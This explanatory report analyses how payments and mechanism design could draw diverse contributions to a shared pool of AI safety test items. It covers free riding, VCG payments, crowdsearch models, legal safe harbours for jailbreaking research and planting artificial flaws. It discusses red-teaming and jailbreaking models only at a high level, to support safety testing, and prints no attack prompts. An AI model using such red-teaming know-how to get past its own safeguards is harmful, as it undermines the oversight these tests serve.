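# Paying contributors to a shared pool of AI safety tests: can incentives secure enough diverse material?

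## What a shared pool of safety tests is and why too little is contributed

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody hostile does. The practice began in military war games, spread to computer security and reached artificial intelligence in earnest around 2022. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, described the AI version as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes this description. OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022.

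A test item is a prompt, scenario or task, with its scoring rule, that can reveal a safety failure in an AI system. For example, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public exercise in autumn 2024 in which participants tried, among other things, to make a meal-planning assistant give harmful advice about food. A prompt that worked, together with a rule for deciding whether an answer counts as harmful, would make a test item that anyone with a similar assistant could run long after the exercise ended. A pool is a shared collection of test items that several labs or evaluators can use. Contributors supply the items, and an operator runs the pool, sets the rules and makes the payments.

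A contributor does all the work of finding and writing up a failure, but everyone who uses the resulting test on a model benefits. Payments might correct this imbalance. Setting them is a problem in mechanism design, the part of economics that starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules that would lead self-interested people to produce it.

### Who writes test items and who would use them

Universities write much of the public material. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced 107 red-teaming datasets and code repositories: 39 came from academia alone, 34 from academics working with companies, 19 from companies alone and 15 from open-source communities. That count excludes what companies keep private, which is probably a great deal. According to Kennedy and colleagues, most of the people able to do expert red teaming at scale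 work for AI labs. In 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* already acknowledged that most organisations doing this work have strong reasons not to share what they find.

Outsiders can do this work too. The 2024 exercise was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. For specialised failures, though, labs have moved from crowdworkers towards physicians, scientists and other domain experts, some reached through contractors. Their pay varies a lot. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) studied more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals who do AI training and evaluation work through the platform micro1. Nearly all kinds of work paid more than the person's usual hourly rate, but the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field,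 credentials and experience.

Labs could use the pool to test a model before release against failures that somebody else discovered. Smaller firms that build applications on other companies' models often cannot afford their own red teaming, and regulators need test material because the EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Tests can be reused because models resemble one another or share a common base, so a way of breaking one often helps to break another. Ten of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed already worked with datasets that other people had made.

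### How a test item loses its value

A pool of ten thousand items can hold far fewer than ten thousand distinct tests, because many items may be near-duplicates. *Intent Laundering* (2026) measured the similarity of items in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and found that over 45 per cent had a near-identical twin in the set. Several practitioners in the interview study also worried about prompts that differ by a few words and add nothing. An item therefore matters to an operator for its marginal value, meaning how much it adds to the worth of the pool given what the pool already holds.

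Leakage can make a score overstate a model's safety, because a model trained on a test item may handle that item well and still fail on similar ones. The extent varies between test sets. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) checked its own safety training data and found 196 of 1,000 prompts from the BeaverTails test, 185 of them word for word, but only 2 of AdvBench's 520. Exact matching also misses altered copies. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that candidate training data for Nvidia's Nemotron models contained test questions that had been translated, paraphrased or given different numbers. The developers removed the ones they caught. Much leakage is unintentional, because web users quickly copy a new test set into repositories, forums and derivative datasets. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) blames this copying for the short life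 of new tests. Some leakage is deliberate and useful, since a lab that trains on a failure may well fix it, but the item then no longer works as a test.

Safety tests can also become less useful as models change. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its five best models score so close together, and so near the ceiling, that the differences are smaller than the statistical noise. By that measure, 29 of the 60 language-model benchmarks it examined were highly saturated. The share was 42.9 per cent among benchmarks under two years old and 54.5 per cent among those over five, but the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping test data private did not visibly prevent saturation, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Most of these benchmarks measure ability. For safety tests, saturation is partly good news,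 since it may mean that models have stopped failing. An item that every current model passes can still catch a relapse in a later one, but it no longer reveals failures in current models.

Esposito and Zhang put leakage and ageing into one formula. An item's power to tell models apart is

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z),

where θ is the item's difficulty, c the capability of the best current models, and z the item's exposure, from 0 for a secret item to 1 for one that developers have fully absorbed. The function φ peaks when difficulty and capability match. As c rises, a fixed item drifts away from the peak, and as z rises its power shrinks towards nothing. Someone must then write a harder replacement, and the authors assume that the cost of doing so climbs faster than the difficulty. The micro1 wages fit that assumption without proving it for safety tests in particular. If it holds, an operator faces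 a bill that recurs and grows.

### Free riding

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an early and wide-ranging set of proposals, already argued that people outside an AI company had too little reason to look for safety problems and report them. Safety tests have the economics of a public good. One lab's use of a test does not stop another from using it, and whoever paid for the test collects only a fraction of its value, which Esposito and Zhang call α. Society would do best if investment continued until the last dollar spent added a dollar of total value across everyone, but a private producer stops much sooner, when the last dollar adds a dollar of value for the producer.

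An invented example shows how much sooner. Suppose common tests probe well-known failures, and rare tests probe failures that few people know how to find. The first common test is worth $160 to all users combined, and the next four are worth $80, $40, $20 and $10. The first rare test is worth $400, and the next four are worth $200, $100, $50 and $25. The values halve because each new test overlaps with the ones before. The tests could come from A, an independent tester; B, a specialist; or C, an AI lab that already has plenty of material but would have to disclose it.

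| Contributor | Cost of a common test | Cost of a rare test | One-off cost of taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, independent tester | $30 | $180 | none |
| B, specialist | $60 | $90 | none |
| C, AI lab | $20 | $40 | $300 |

C's $300 is a participation cost: C bears it once, whether it hands over one test or ten.

If five users share the benefit equally and contributors are not paid, α is one fifth. A user with A's costs would make the first common test, which costs $30 and brings that user $32, but not the second, which costs another $30 and brings only $16. A user with B's costs would not make the first rare test, which costs $90 and would bring that user $80. The pool therefore ends up with one common test and no rare ones, even though the first rare test would be worth more than four times its cost to the five users together. The user who makes the common test gains $2 after costs,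 while each of the other four free rides and gains $32.

Under the best plan, leaving C out for the moment, A makes three common tests, because the third is worth $40 and costs $30, while a fourth would be worth only $20. B makes three rare tests, because a fourth would be worth $50 and cost $90. Users gain $980 and the work costs $360, so the surplus is $620, compared with $130 from the unpaid pool.

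C is the cheapest source of both kinds. If C supplied everything, the surplus before the disclosure cost would be $810, which is $190 more than A and B can produce. So C should join only if disclosure costs it less than $190. At a disclosure cost of $300, the best pool leaves out C's material.

Unlike a lighthouse, a pool can restrict access to those who contribute. This gives labs a reason to contribute, because they want the tests. It gives little reason to outside testers such as A and B, who may have no model to test, so their incentive will mostly have to be money. Restricting access also loses the benefit that excluded users would have gained, even though letting one more person use an existing test costs almost nothing.

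### What a good mechanism has to do

The operator in this example needs a mechanism, meaning published rules that determine requested amounts, payments and access from what contributors report and submit. An obvious candidate is reimbursement, in which the operator asks all contributors for their costs, works out the best plan, and pays each one the cost it reported. If A truthfully reports $30, it makes three common tests and earns no profit. If A instead reports $59, just under B's $60, the operator still buys from A, but only two tests, because the third is worth $40. A makes a profit of $58, and the pool loses a test worth $10 more than it cost to make. Sellers of training data face the same temptation, and *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) shows that it persists even in a very simple data market.

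A mechanism is incentive-compatible when each contributor does best by reporting truthfully and doing the work asked. Reimbursement is not incentive-compatible. The strength of the guarantee depends on what contributors must believe about each other. A dominant strategy is one that is best for a contributor whatever the others do, so when honesty is dominant, nobody has to guess how others will act. Under reimbursement, A does have to guess, because A's report of $59 would have lost the sale if B had reported $45. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. The unpaid pool with its single common test is a Nash equilibrium, so an equilibrium can be a poor outcome. Honesty can also be a Nash equilibrium without being dominant. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (2023) gives an example in which people pool data to estimate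 an average. Its rules give each participant a reason to collect enough data and share it truthfully, provided that all the others do so.

Nobody has to take part, so the mechanism should also be individually rational, meaning that no contributor is worse off for joining. C's payments must cover both the cost of its tests and the $300.

Budget balance means that the operator's payments match its income. *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing* (2025) adopts a weaker form for language-model data, which requires only that payments not exceed the value the data create for the buyer. In the best plan above, that limit is $980. Requiring truthfulness makes balance harder to achieve. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) notes that exact balance is generally impossible even in the standard truthful mechanisms, so the planner has to add its own money.

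### Why one price for every test fails

The simplest way to pay is a flat price per accepted test, with a cap of, say, five tests per contributor in each category. This buys the wrong tests, but it does well on some of these criteria. Contributors don't have to report their costs, and each has a dominant strategy, which is to make the tests that cost less than the price and to join only if the profit covers any participation cost.

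At $50 per test, only A's common tests are worth making. B's costs are too high in both categories, and C would clear $200 on ten tests, which doesn't cover the $300. The operator therefore gets five common tests and no rare ones. At $100 per test, everybody joins and fills every profitable quota, so the operator gets fifteen common tests and ten rare ones. If values keep halving, those tests are worth about $1,120, but the operator pays $2,500 for them.

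| Rule | Tests in the pool | Payments | Worth to users | Cost to contributors | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 3 common, 3 rare | depends on the mechanism | $980 | $360 | $620 |
| Flat $50 | 5 common | $250 | $310 | $150 | $160 |
| Flat $70 | 15 common, 5 rare | $1,400 | about $1,095 | $1,050 | about $45 |
| Flat $100 | 15 common, 10 rare | $2,500 | about $1,120 | $1,500 | about −$380 |

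No price in between works either. Above $60, C joins and B starts making common tests, so the pool fills with duplicates before the price reaches the $90 at which B's rare tests become profitable. With this cap, a flat price can produce a surplus of at most $160, about a quarter of what is possible.

Real payment schemes are usually a little more refined. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test of knowledge, not safety, offered contributors $0.50 to $0.70 per question, plus 5 per cent for material from one or two subject areas and 10 per cent for more than two. The rate per question rose with the size of the contribution up to 2,000 questions and was much lower beyond that. This may suit a project that needs volume. In the example here, the first rare test is worth two and a half times the first common one, and the fifth test of either kind is worth a sixteenth of the first, so a bonus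 of a few per cent would hardly change what contributors produce.

An operator who knew every cost could get the best plan by paying $31 for each common test and $91 for each rare one, and accepting at most three tests from each contributor in each category. A would supply the common tests, B would supply the rare ones, and C would supply none. The operator would pay $366 in total. But only the contributors know the costs, and they gain by exaggerating them.

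### Where the theory comes from

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an incentive mechanism designed for a shared pool of safety tests, or to have tried one on such a pool, though some related work comes close. The theory comes from data sharing, procurement and bug bounties.

*Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, April 2024) is the closest written proposal. An independent organiser would recruit red-teamers and, separately, validators to judge their findings. The model's developer would pay. Rewards would rise with the harm and novelty of each finding, but the brief gives no formula, and each exercise would cover only one developer's model. The same three economists later tested such a rule on 1,075 online participants, in experiments that Walter reports in a chapter of *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026).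 Paying for harm multiplied by novelty backfired. They knew of no earlier experiment on how to coordinate several human testers working at once, so the evidence is thin.

The closest design for the pool itself is PeerBench, a prototype that Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built and describe in *Benchmarking is Broken*. Contributors write secret tests and put down collateral, reviewers grade the tests, and the operator retires and publishes old tests. PeerBench covers mathematics, coding and translation, not safety, and its designers ask others to work on the mechanism design.

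Each of the borrowed theories fits only in part. Work on data sharing addresses free riding and faked contributions, but it often assumes that another honest sample always helps a little, which is not true of a prompt the pool already has. Procurement theory supplies payment rules for sellers who hide their costs, and data-market researchers have already adapted these rules. Bug bounties are cash rewards for reporting software flaws. In the model in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), only the first valid report of a flaw earns anything, which discourages copies. But the buyer in that model is a single vendor fixing its own product, so the model does not address who should pay for the benefit to everyone else. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) works out payments for open contests in which one person can enter under many names, a problem any open pool would share. Those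 contests have a score that measures each improvement, whereas a pool's operator first has to decide what a new test is worth.

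## Getting outside testers to take part when searching is costly

In the example above, starting work cost A and B nothing. Real outside testers bear most of their costs before they know whether they will find anything. To get them to join, an operator has to raise their expected earnings or lower the cost of trying.

### What taking part costs

The most obvious burden on testers is the time a search takes. In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024) say that searching for software flaws involves reading and understanding the system, writing a program, designing an environment to attack it in, and giving up whatever else the tester could have done. Red-teaming an unfamiliar AI system involves similar work, much of it unpaid. As Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026) note in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, bug bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw, so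 testers earn nothing if they find no flaws or find only those that others have already reported.

Some of the work is also distressing. To check whether a model will produce racist propaganda, a tester may have to write to it as a white supremacist would. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can be harder on people than moderating content, because the tester helps create the material. It cites red-teamers who report guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. The evidence comes from interviews, press accounts and comparisons with other kinds of work, so it doesn't show how common such harm is. Red-teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positively about their tasks.

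Confidentiality is another obstacle to taking part. Labs encourage red-teamers to keep their discoveries secret, and some require it. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported in 2026 that Anthropic, in its disclosure policy, tells researchers not to reveal a vulnerability to a third party without notice from the company, which wants to coordinate the timing. The operator of a shared pool is a third party, so a tester who finds a failure under such terms may have to wait before offering it to the pool, and can't use it to build a reputation in the meantime.

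An operator can lower several of these costs without raising the reward. Good documentation, a ready-made test environment and free access to models cost money once and save every tester time. Confidentiality terms can expire, and they can cover the test item while letting testers say they found something. The operator could also issue certificates of success, which testers could use to get into later programmes. For distressing work, OpenAI's guidance recommends mental health resources and informed consent, and an operator could also let testers choose their subjects. It is harder to reduce the risk that testers do the work and earn nothing. Telling them what the pool already holds would keep them from producing duplicates, but it would also leak the tests, so the operator could publish little more than categories.

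### Legal exposure

Most leading AI services require an account, and their terms have forbidden much of what red-teamers do. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of seven developers and found widespread bans on jailbreaking (getting a model past its safety restrictions), with no clear exception for research. They also knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its images copied existing work. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. Companies could also sue testers under US laws against hacking and bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works.

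For a pool that needs diverse tests, the effect on what people choose to study may matter more than the money. Longpre and colleagues report from conversations with other researchers that uncertainty gives people a reason to pick milder attacks, or to test text when images would reveal more. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker adds that researchers without connections to elite labs fear losing their accounts and perhaps their chances of a job at those labs. This evidence is informal and probably understates the problem, because the conversations did not include people whom the rules deterred altogether.

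Longpre and colleagues propose two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules, and the company isn't the sole judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises either not to suspend their accounts or to restore them after an appeal. Universities or nonprofits could vet the researchers, give them access and take responsibility for any misuse. The operator of a pool could take on that role.

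It could not make the promises itself, however, because it doesn't own the systems under test. HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Adopters agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers whom third parties pursue. But the protection covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls, so a pool covering five labs' models would need all five to sign something like it. A year earlier, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief by several of the researchers behind the 2024 proposal, found no major developer offering comprehensive protection.

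US law fills few of the gaps. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (disclose.io, 2026) points out that the policy also gives researchers no right they could enforce in court. It reviewed ten state bills on frontier AI, four of them already law, and found no safe harbour in any of them for good-faith security research that uses a frontier model.

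In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI research from the ban on bypassing technical locks. It reasoned that the obstacles came from companies' control of their platforms, not from the ban, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the reasoning because the final rule clarified that common techniques for testing AI don't violate the ban. This removes one legal worry but doesn't change companies' terms of service. The next round of exemptions is open for comment until March 2027, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

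Two limits remain even if every lab cooperates. First, a company can waive its own legal claims but can't exempt testers from criminal law, and in some places it is a crime to generate certain images for any purpose. An operator should leave such material out unless a government has authorised the work. Second, some models are not open to testers. An operator can instead use models with public weights, which testers can run on their own machines without risking an account. Failures often carry over from one model to another, but somebody would still have to check each test on the closed models.

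### Why an unlimited crowd can still miss a flaw

*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models how private costs like these affect the chance of finding a flaw. An operator invites n people to look for one flaw and offers a prize V. Each person knows their own search cost but only the probability distribution of everyone else's. Anyone who searches finds the flaw with probability q, independently of the others. If several people find it, the operator gives the prize to one of them at random.

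Because a higher cost only makes searching less attractive, everyone follows a threshold rule: search if your cost is at most c*, and otherwise stay out. Let F(c*) be the chance that a given person's cost is at or below the threshold. Then nF(c*) people search on average, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − qF(c*))ⁿ.

All searchers have the same chance of winning, so each one's chance is P divided by the expected number of searchers. A person whose cost is exactly c* must be indifferent between searching and staying out. That gives the equilibrium condition:

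c* = V × P / (nF(c*)).

The left side is the threshold cost, and the right side is the prize times the chance of winning it. If more people searched than this condition allows, some of them would expect to lose money and drop out.

In the paper's main numerical example, V is 1, q is one half, and costs are spread evenly between 1/4 and 5/4. If one unit is $1,000, the prize is $1,000 and a tester's lowest possible cost is $250.

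| People invited | Highest cost at which someone searches | Expected number of searchers | Chance that somebody finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $378 | 1.3 | 48% |
| 100 | $277 | 2.7 | 74% |
| 1,000 | $253 | 3.1 | 79% |
| No limit | $250 | 3.2 | 80% |

The size of the prize sets the ceiling. Even the cheapest tester needs to expect $250, and the operator never pays more than $1,000, so the prize can support at most four searchers on average. The actual limit is 3.2, because the operator keeps the prize when nobody succeeds. People also decide separately whether to search, so the number of searchers varies and is occasionally zero. As a result, the search fails about one time in five, however many people are invited.

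When the lowest cost is zero, the ceiling disappears. With costs spread evenly from zero to $1,000, the chance of success is 78 per cent with 10 people invited and 99.4 per cent with 100. The threshold still falls as the crowd grows, to about $100 with 100 people and $22 with 2,000. But a larger crowd includes more people with very low costs, so the expected number of searchers rises from 10 to about 45. The same holds if some people enjoy the search enough to do it for nothing. Some red-teamers evidently do, but an operator can't count on finding such volunteers among physicians or chemists, whose time is expensive and whose tests may be the rare ones.

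By the same equations, if 100 people are invited in the first example, cutting each person's cost by $125 raises the chance of success from 74 to about 93 per cent. Doubling the prize instead raises it to about 96 per cent, but the operator then expects to pay out about $1,910, compared with $930. Documentation or legal cover that saves each tester $125 can therefore raise the chance of success almost as much as adding $1,000 to the prize.

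Even the best prize leaves some chance that the search fails. Gersbach and colleagues derive this prize for a very large crowd when the flaw is worth W to the operator. The probability of failure is then the lowest cost divided by Wq. For a flaw worth $4,000 in the first example, the best prize is about $1,190 and the search fails one time in eight. If the lowest cost halves to $125, the best prize drops to about $740 and the failure rate to one in sixteen.

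### When more invitations make things worse

Each new invitation adds a possible searcher but discourages the others from searching, and the second effect can outweigh the first. Two examples from *Crowdsearch* show this, again treating one unit as $1,000. In both, search costs range from zero to $1,000 and anyone who searches is sure to find the flaw. In the first, the prize is $1,000 and most people's costs are close to the maximum. In the second, the prize is $1,999 and costs are evenly spread.

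| People invited | Mostly high costs: threshold | Mostly high costs: success | Large prize: threshold | Large prize: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $915 | 31.1% | $1,000 | 99.99% |
| 3 | $895 | 29.2% | $814 | 99.4% |
| 4 | $883 | 29.2% | $704 | 99.2% |
| 5 | $874 | 29.5% | $630 | 99.3% |
| 6 | $867 | 29.9% | $576 | 99.4% |

When most people's search costs are high, a small fall in the cost threshold for searching excludes many of them. Inviting four people instead of two lowers the threshold by only $32, but it cuts each person's chance of searching from 17 to 8 per cent, so four invitations produce slightly fewer searchers on average than two.

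These losses are small, and Gersbach and colleagues prove that they vanish when the flaw is hard enough to find, because searchers then rarely compete for the same prize. Under mild conditions on costs, the chance of success also rises again once the crowd is large. An operator looking for obscure failures can mostly ignore these losses.

Fewer outsiders search when somebody else will search regardless of the reward, such as an in-house expert whom the operator pays separately, because they know that the expert may take the prize. In the high-cost example, adding an expert with an 11 per cent chance of success to two outsiders lowers the overall chance of success from 31.1 to 29.2 per cent. An automated attack tool that competed for the same prizes would have a similar effect.

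Gal-Or and colleagues reach a related result for private bug bounties, in which ethical hackers race malicious ones to find each severe flaw. They find that the vendor does best by inviting fewer ethical hackers than the attackers it expects, though it should invite more as the threat grows.

### One prize or several

For a fixed total of prize money, a single prize attracts the most searchers. Anyone who finds the flaw has some chance of winning the first prize, but a second prize is awarded only if at least two people find it. Moving money from the first prize to the second therefore makes each searcher less likely to receive it, which lowers the highest search cost at which people will take part.

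The operator may still prefer to split the prize money, because it keeps any prize that nobody wins. Suppose there are two testers, each equally likely to have any search cost between zero and $1,000, a flaw worth $2,000 to the operator that any searcher will find, and $1,000 in prize money. With a single prize, there is an 89 per cent chance that the flaw will be found, and the operator expects to pay $889 and have $889 left. Prizes of $750 and $250 lower the chance to 84 per cent, but they also lower the expected payment to $720, which leaves the operator with $960 on average.

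Splitting the prize helps only because $1,000 was too large. A single prize of about $857 would produce the same 84 per cent and the same $960. In this model, an operator who can choose the size of the prize doesn't need a second one. This suits a pool because a second copy of a test is worth very little.

### Planting a flaw to attract testers

A prize for a flaw that may not exist gives testers little reason to search. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* proposes that the organiser also insert a flaw and offer a reward for finding it. The planted flaw is worthless to the organiser, but it gives testers a better chance of earning something, and those who come for it also search for real flaws. One planted flaw is enough. Its only purpose is to attract testers, so money for planted flaws is best spent on the one that is easiest to find.

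The paper's example has two testers, whose search costs are again spread evenly between zero and $1,000. There is a 50 per cent chance that a real flaw exists, and if it does, each tester who searches has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. Finding it is worth $2,000 to the organiser, who can promise only $500 in rewards. If all $500 goes on the real flaw, testers search when their cost is below about $121, and the organiser's expected gain is $88. Adding a planted flaw that every searcher will find can raise the threshold to $222 and the gain to $111. The chance of catching a real flaw, if one exists, rises from 12 to 21 per cent.

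Rewards of about $340 for the real flaw and $160 for the planted one would achieve this. (The split printed in the paper, $286 and $214, doesn't satisfy the paper's own equilibrium equation.)

The organiser's expected spending more than triples, from $29 to $99. Planting a flaw is still worthwhile here because the organiser can't promise a large enough reward for the real flaw alone. With a budget of $941 or more, it could reach the best level of participation without planting anything. A planted flaw is most useful when the budget is small, real flaws are likely to exist and finding them is valuable. These conditions seem to fit a new pool of safety tests.

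Testers have to believe that the planted flaw exists. Before the search, the organiser could publish a cryptographic commitment to the flaw, which works like a sealed envelope: the organiser can't change what's inside and reveals it when the search ends. Lodging a description of the flaw with a notary would also work. The organiser can also use the number of people who report the planted flaw to estimate roughly how many are searching, and can read those people's other reports first.

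In ordinary software, planting a flaw means changing a few lines of code. With an AI system, an operator could retrain a test copy so that it wrongly complies with one kind of request. But retraining may also change other behaviour, and testers might then report failures that the released model doesn't have. It would be safer to leave the model unchanged and weaken something around it, for instance by switching off one rule in a filter. Either way, the operator needs a copy that it controls. A simpler option is to reward the first tester who rediscovers a real failure that a lab has found and kept secret, since this doesn't require planting a flaw.

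The scheme also depends on a single search covering both planted and real flaws. The model assumes that anyone who searches looks for both, but in practice a tester could find the planted flaw in ten minutes, collect the reward and leave. An operator would therefore want to place the planted flaw where testers find it only after doing the kind of work that also exposes real failures. This would make the planted flaw harder to find, and so less attractive to testers.

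### From one flaw to many tests

A pool needs many different finds, but the basic model has a single flaw and a yes-or-no decision to search. Gersbach and colleagues show that the model is easy to extend to more flaws. With several types of flaw, the prize per flaw is multiplied by the expected number of flaws and the chance of winning each one, and the threshold cost is the sum of these products across all types. Most of the earlier results still hold.

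In the extended model, testers still can't choose where to look, so raising the prize for a rare type of failure brings in more people, who then find more of every type. Real testers do choose, and someone with a reliable trick for producing common failures will keep using it unless rare ones pay better for the effort. Everybody else who knows the trick will do the same. An operator can use the model to judge how much total reward will bring people in, but not how to divide it so that they look in different places.

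It also assumes that each person's luck is independent of everyone else's. Testers with similar training probably notice and miss the same things, so a large crowd of them would find less than the formulas suggest. That is a reason to spend on lowering costs for the kinds of testers the crowd lacks, even if recruiting more of the usual ones would be cheaper.

A pool has one advantage over a hunt for a single flaw, because a tester who has learned a system can spread the cost of learning over many tests. The payments still have to cover that cost. In the best plan from the earlier example, A makes three common tests at $31 each and earns a profit of $3. If learning the system costs A $50, A stays away and the pool is worse off, because common tests from B would add only $120 of surplus, compared with $140 from A after the learning cost.

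Raising the price per test to $47 would cover A's costs, but the third test is worth less than that. Paying A $50 to join and $31 per test would get A to take part for $143 in total. However, the operator would have to know both of A's costs to set these amounts, and a payment for joining also attracts people who join and then do nothing.

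## Setting how much each contributor supplies and what each is paid

An operator that can trust every submission and knows every cost orders tests until the next one would be worth less than it costs, and reimburses the contributors for their costs. In the earlier example, that costs a little over $360. Setting quantities and payments gets harder when the operator has no money or doesn't know the costs.

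### Sharing without money

A group of labs could simply agree to swap tests. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar arrangement, in which contributors pool data to estimate unknown averages. Each contributor's penalty is its estimation error plus what it spends collecting data. Sharing can reduce both because everyone can use the same data.

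In one numerical example, three contributors want to estimate one number. Each data point costs the first contributor 0.033, the second 0.066 and the third 0.1, in the same units as the error.

| Plan | Data points each collects | Penalty of each | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works alone | 55, 39, 32 | 3.63, 5.14, 6.32 | 15.1 |
| Lowest total penalty | 95, 0, 0 | 4.19, 1.05, 1.05 | 6.3 |
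| Lowest total with nobody worse off than alone | 71, 7, 0 | 3.63, 1.72, 1.28 | 6.6 |
| Equal penalties | 41, 21, 14 | 2.69 each | 8.1 |

The plan with the lowest total penalty gives all the work to the contributor with the lowest cost per data point, who would do better alone. That contributor's loss from joining grows with the size of the group. If σ measures the noise in the data and c is the cost of a data point, a contributor working alone collects σ/√c points and bears a penalty of 2σ√c. Doing all the work for a group of m raises that penalty to (√m + 1/√m)σ√c, which is about five times the solo penalty when the group has 100 members.

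Clinton and colleagues therefore take as their baseline the lowest total penalty that leaves nobody worse off than working alone. In the example, this condition raises the total by only about 5 per cent, but the cheapest contributor gains nothing from joining, while the other two gain a lot. With money, the group could drop the condition and keep the plan with the lowest total penalty. The other two would need to pay the cheapest contributor only 0.56 between them, and they save more than 9 compared with working alone.

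The baseline is individually rational, meaning no contributor does worse than it would alone, but it is not incentive-compatible, because a contributor can gain by departing from the plan. The second contributor's seven data points cost it 0.46, and if it collected none, its penalty would fall from 1.72 to about 1.41. Clinton and colleagues' mechanism gives some contributors with higher costs more work than the baseline does, so that several people collect the same kind of data where possible. It then compares their submissions and returns less accurate information to anyone whose data don't match the others'. Following the plan honestly is a Nash equilibrium under this mechanism, which is also individually rational.

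The total penalty in that equilibrium is at most on the order of √m times the baseline. If every contributor gains from sharing each kind of data separately, it is at most eight times the baseline. These guarantees are weak for small groups. When m contributors have equal costs, working alone produces a total penalty √m times the best possible one, so the eightfold limit improves on what individual rationality already guarantees only when the group has more than 64 members. The mechanism may do much better than its worst case, but the theory doesn't show how much five or ten labs would gain.

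Clinton and colleagues also prove three limits on what any mechanism without money can achieve:

- If honest participation is a dominant strategy, every contributor bears at least half its solo penalty, however large the group.
- The same limit applies if the mechanism guarantees that a contributor will do no worse than alone whatever the others do.
- In the worst case, the total penalty in every Nash equilibrium is at least √m/4 times the baseline.

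The limit is one half because the others might collect nothing. A contributor whose strategy must work even then has to collect as much as it would alone, and the cost of doing so is half its solo penalty. With 100 equal-cost contributors, the best plan would cut each one's penalty to a tenth of its solo penalty.

In the worst case behind the √m/4 result, only one contributor can collect a certain kind of data, and everybody else can collect only another kind. Under the best plan, that contributor would collect √m times as much data as it would for its own use. In equilibrium it collects only what it would for its own use, because it could fabricate the rest and nobody else has data that would expose the fabrication. With m = 100 contributors, the group gets a tenth of the data it wants from that contributor.

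A specialist with rare tests is in a similar position. The result may be too pessimistic for a pool, because an operator can check a test by running it on a model, while nobody can check a lone measurement of an unknown average. Still, it suggests that swapping works worst for material that only one member has. The analysis also assumes that everyone's costs are public.

### Hidden costs when contributors compete

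When only the contributors know their costs, they may exaggerate them. The standard remedy is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. The operator asks contributors for their costs, chooses the plan with the highest surplus, and pays each contributor its reported cost plus the amount by which its participation raises that surplus.

In the earlier example, the best plan has a surplus of $620. Without A, B would make two common tests as well as its three rare ones, and the surplus would be $550. A therefore receives its $90 cost plus the $70 difference. Without B, the best plan would include C despite the $300 disclosure cost, and the surplus would be $510. B therefore receives its $270 cost plus the $110 difference. C supplies no tests and receives no payment. The operator pays $540 in total for tests worth $980.

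A can no longer gain by reporting a cost of $59 instead of $30. If it did, the operator would order two common tests instead of three and pay A $120, leaving A with a profit of $60 instead of $70. Reporting costs truthfully is a dominant strategy. The operator doesn't have to guess anyone's costs, though it does have to know what the tests are worth.

The payments stay moderate because contributors can replace one another. B's $380 would be higher if C couldn't make the same tests. If nobody else could make rare tests, their whole value would depend on B, so the operator would pay B $700 for three tests worth $700, and users would gain nothing after payments.

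### Hidden costs when there is only one source

An operator with only one source can do better by offering a menu of fixed deals. Suppose only B can supply rare tests, and B's cost per test is equally likely to be $90 or $150. B knows which it is, but the operator doesn't. The first four rare tests are still worth $400, $200, $100 and $50 to the operator. If the operator knew B's cost, it would buy three tests for $270 if the cost were $90, and two for $300 if it were $150.

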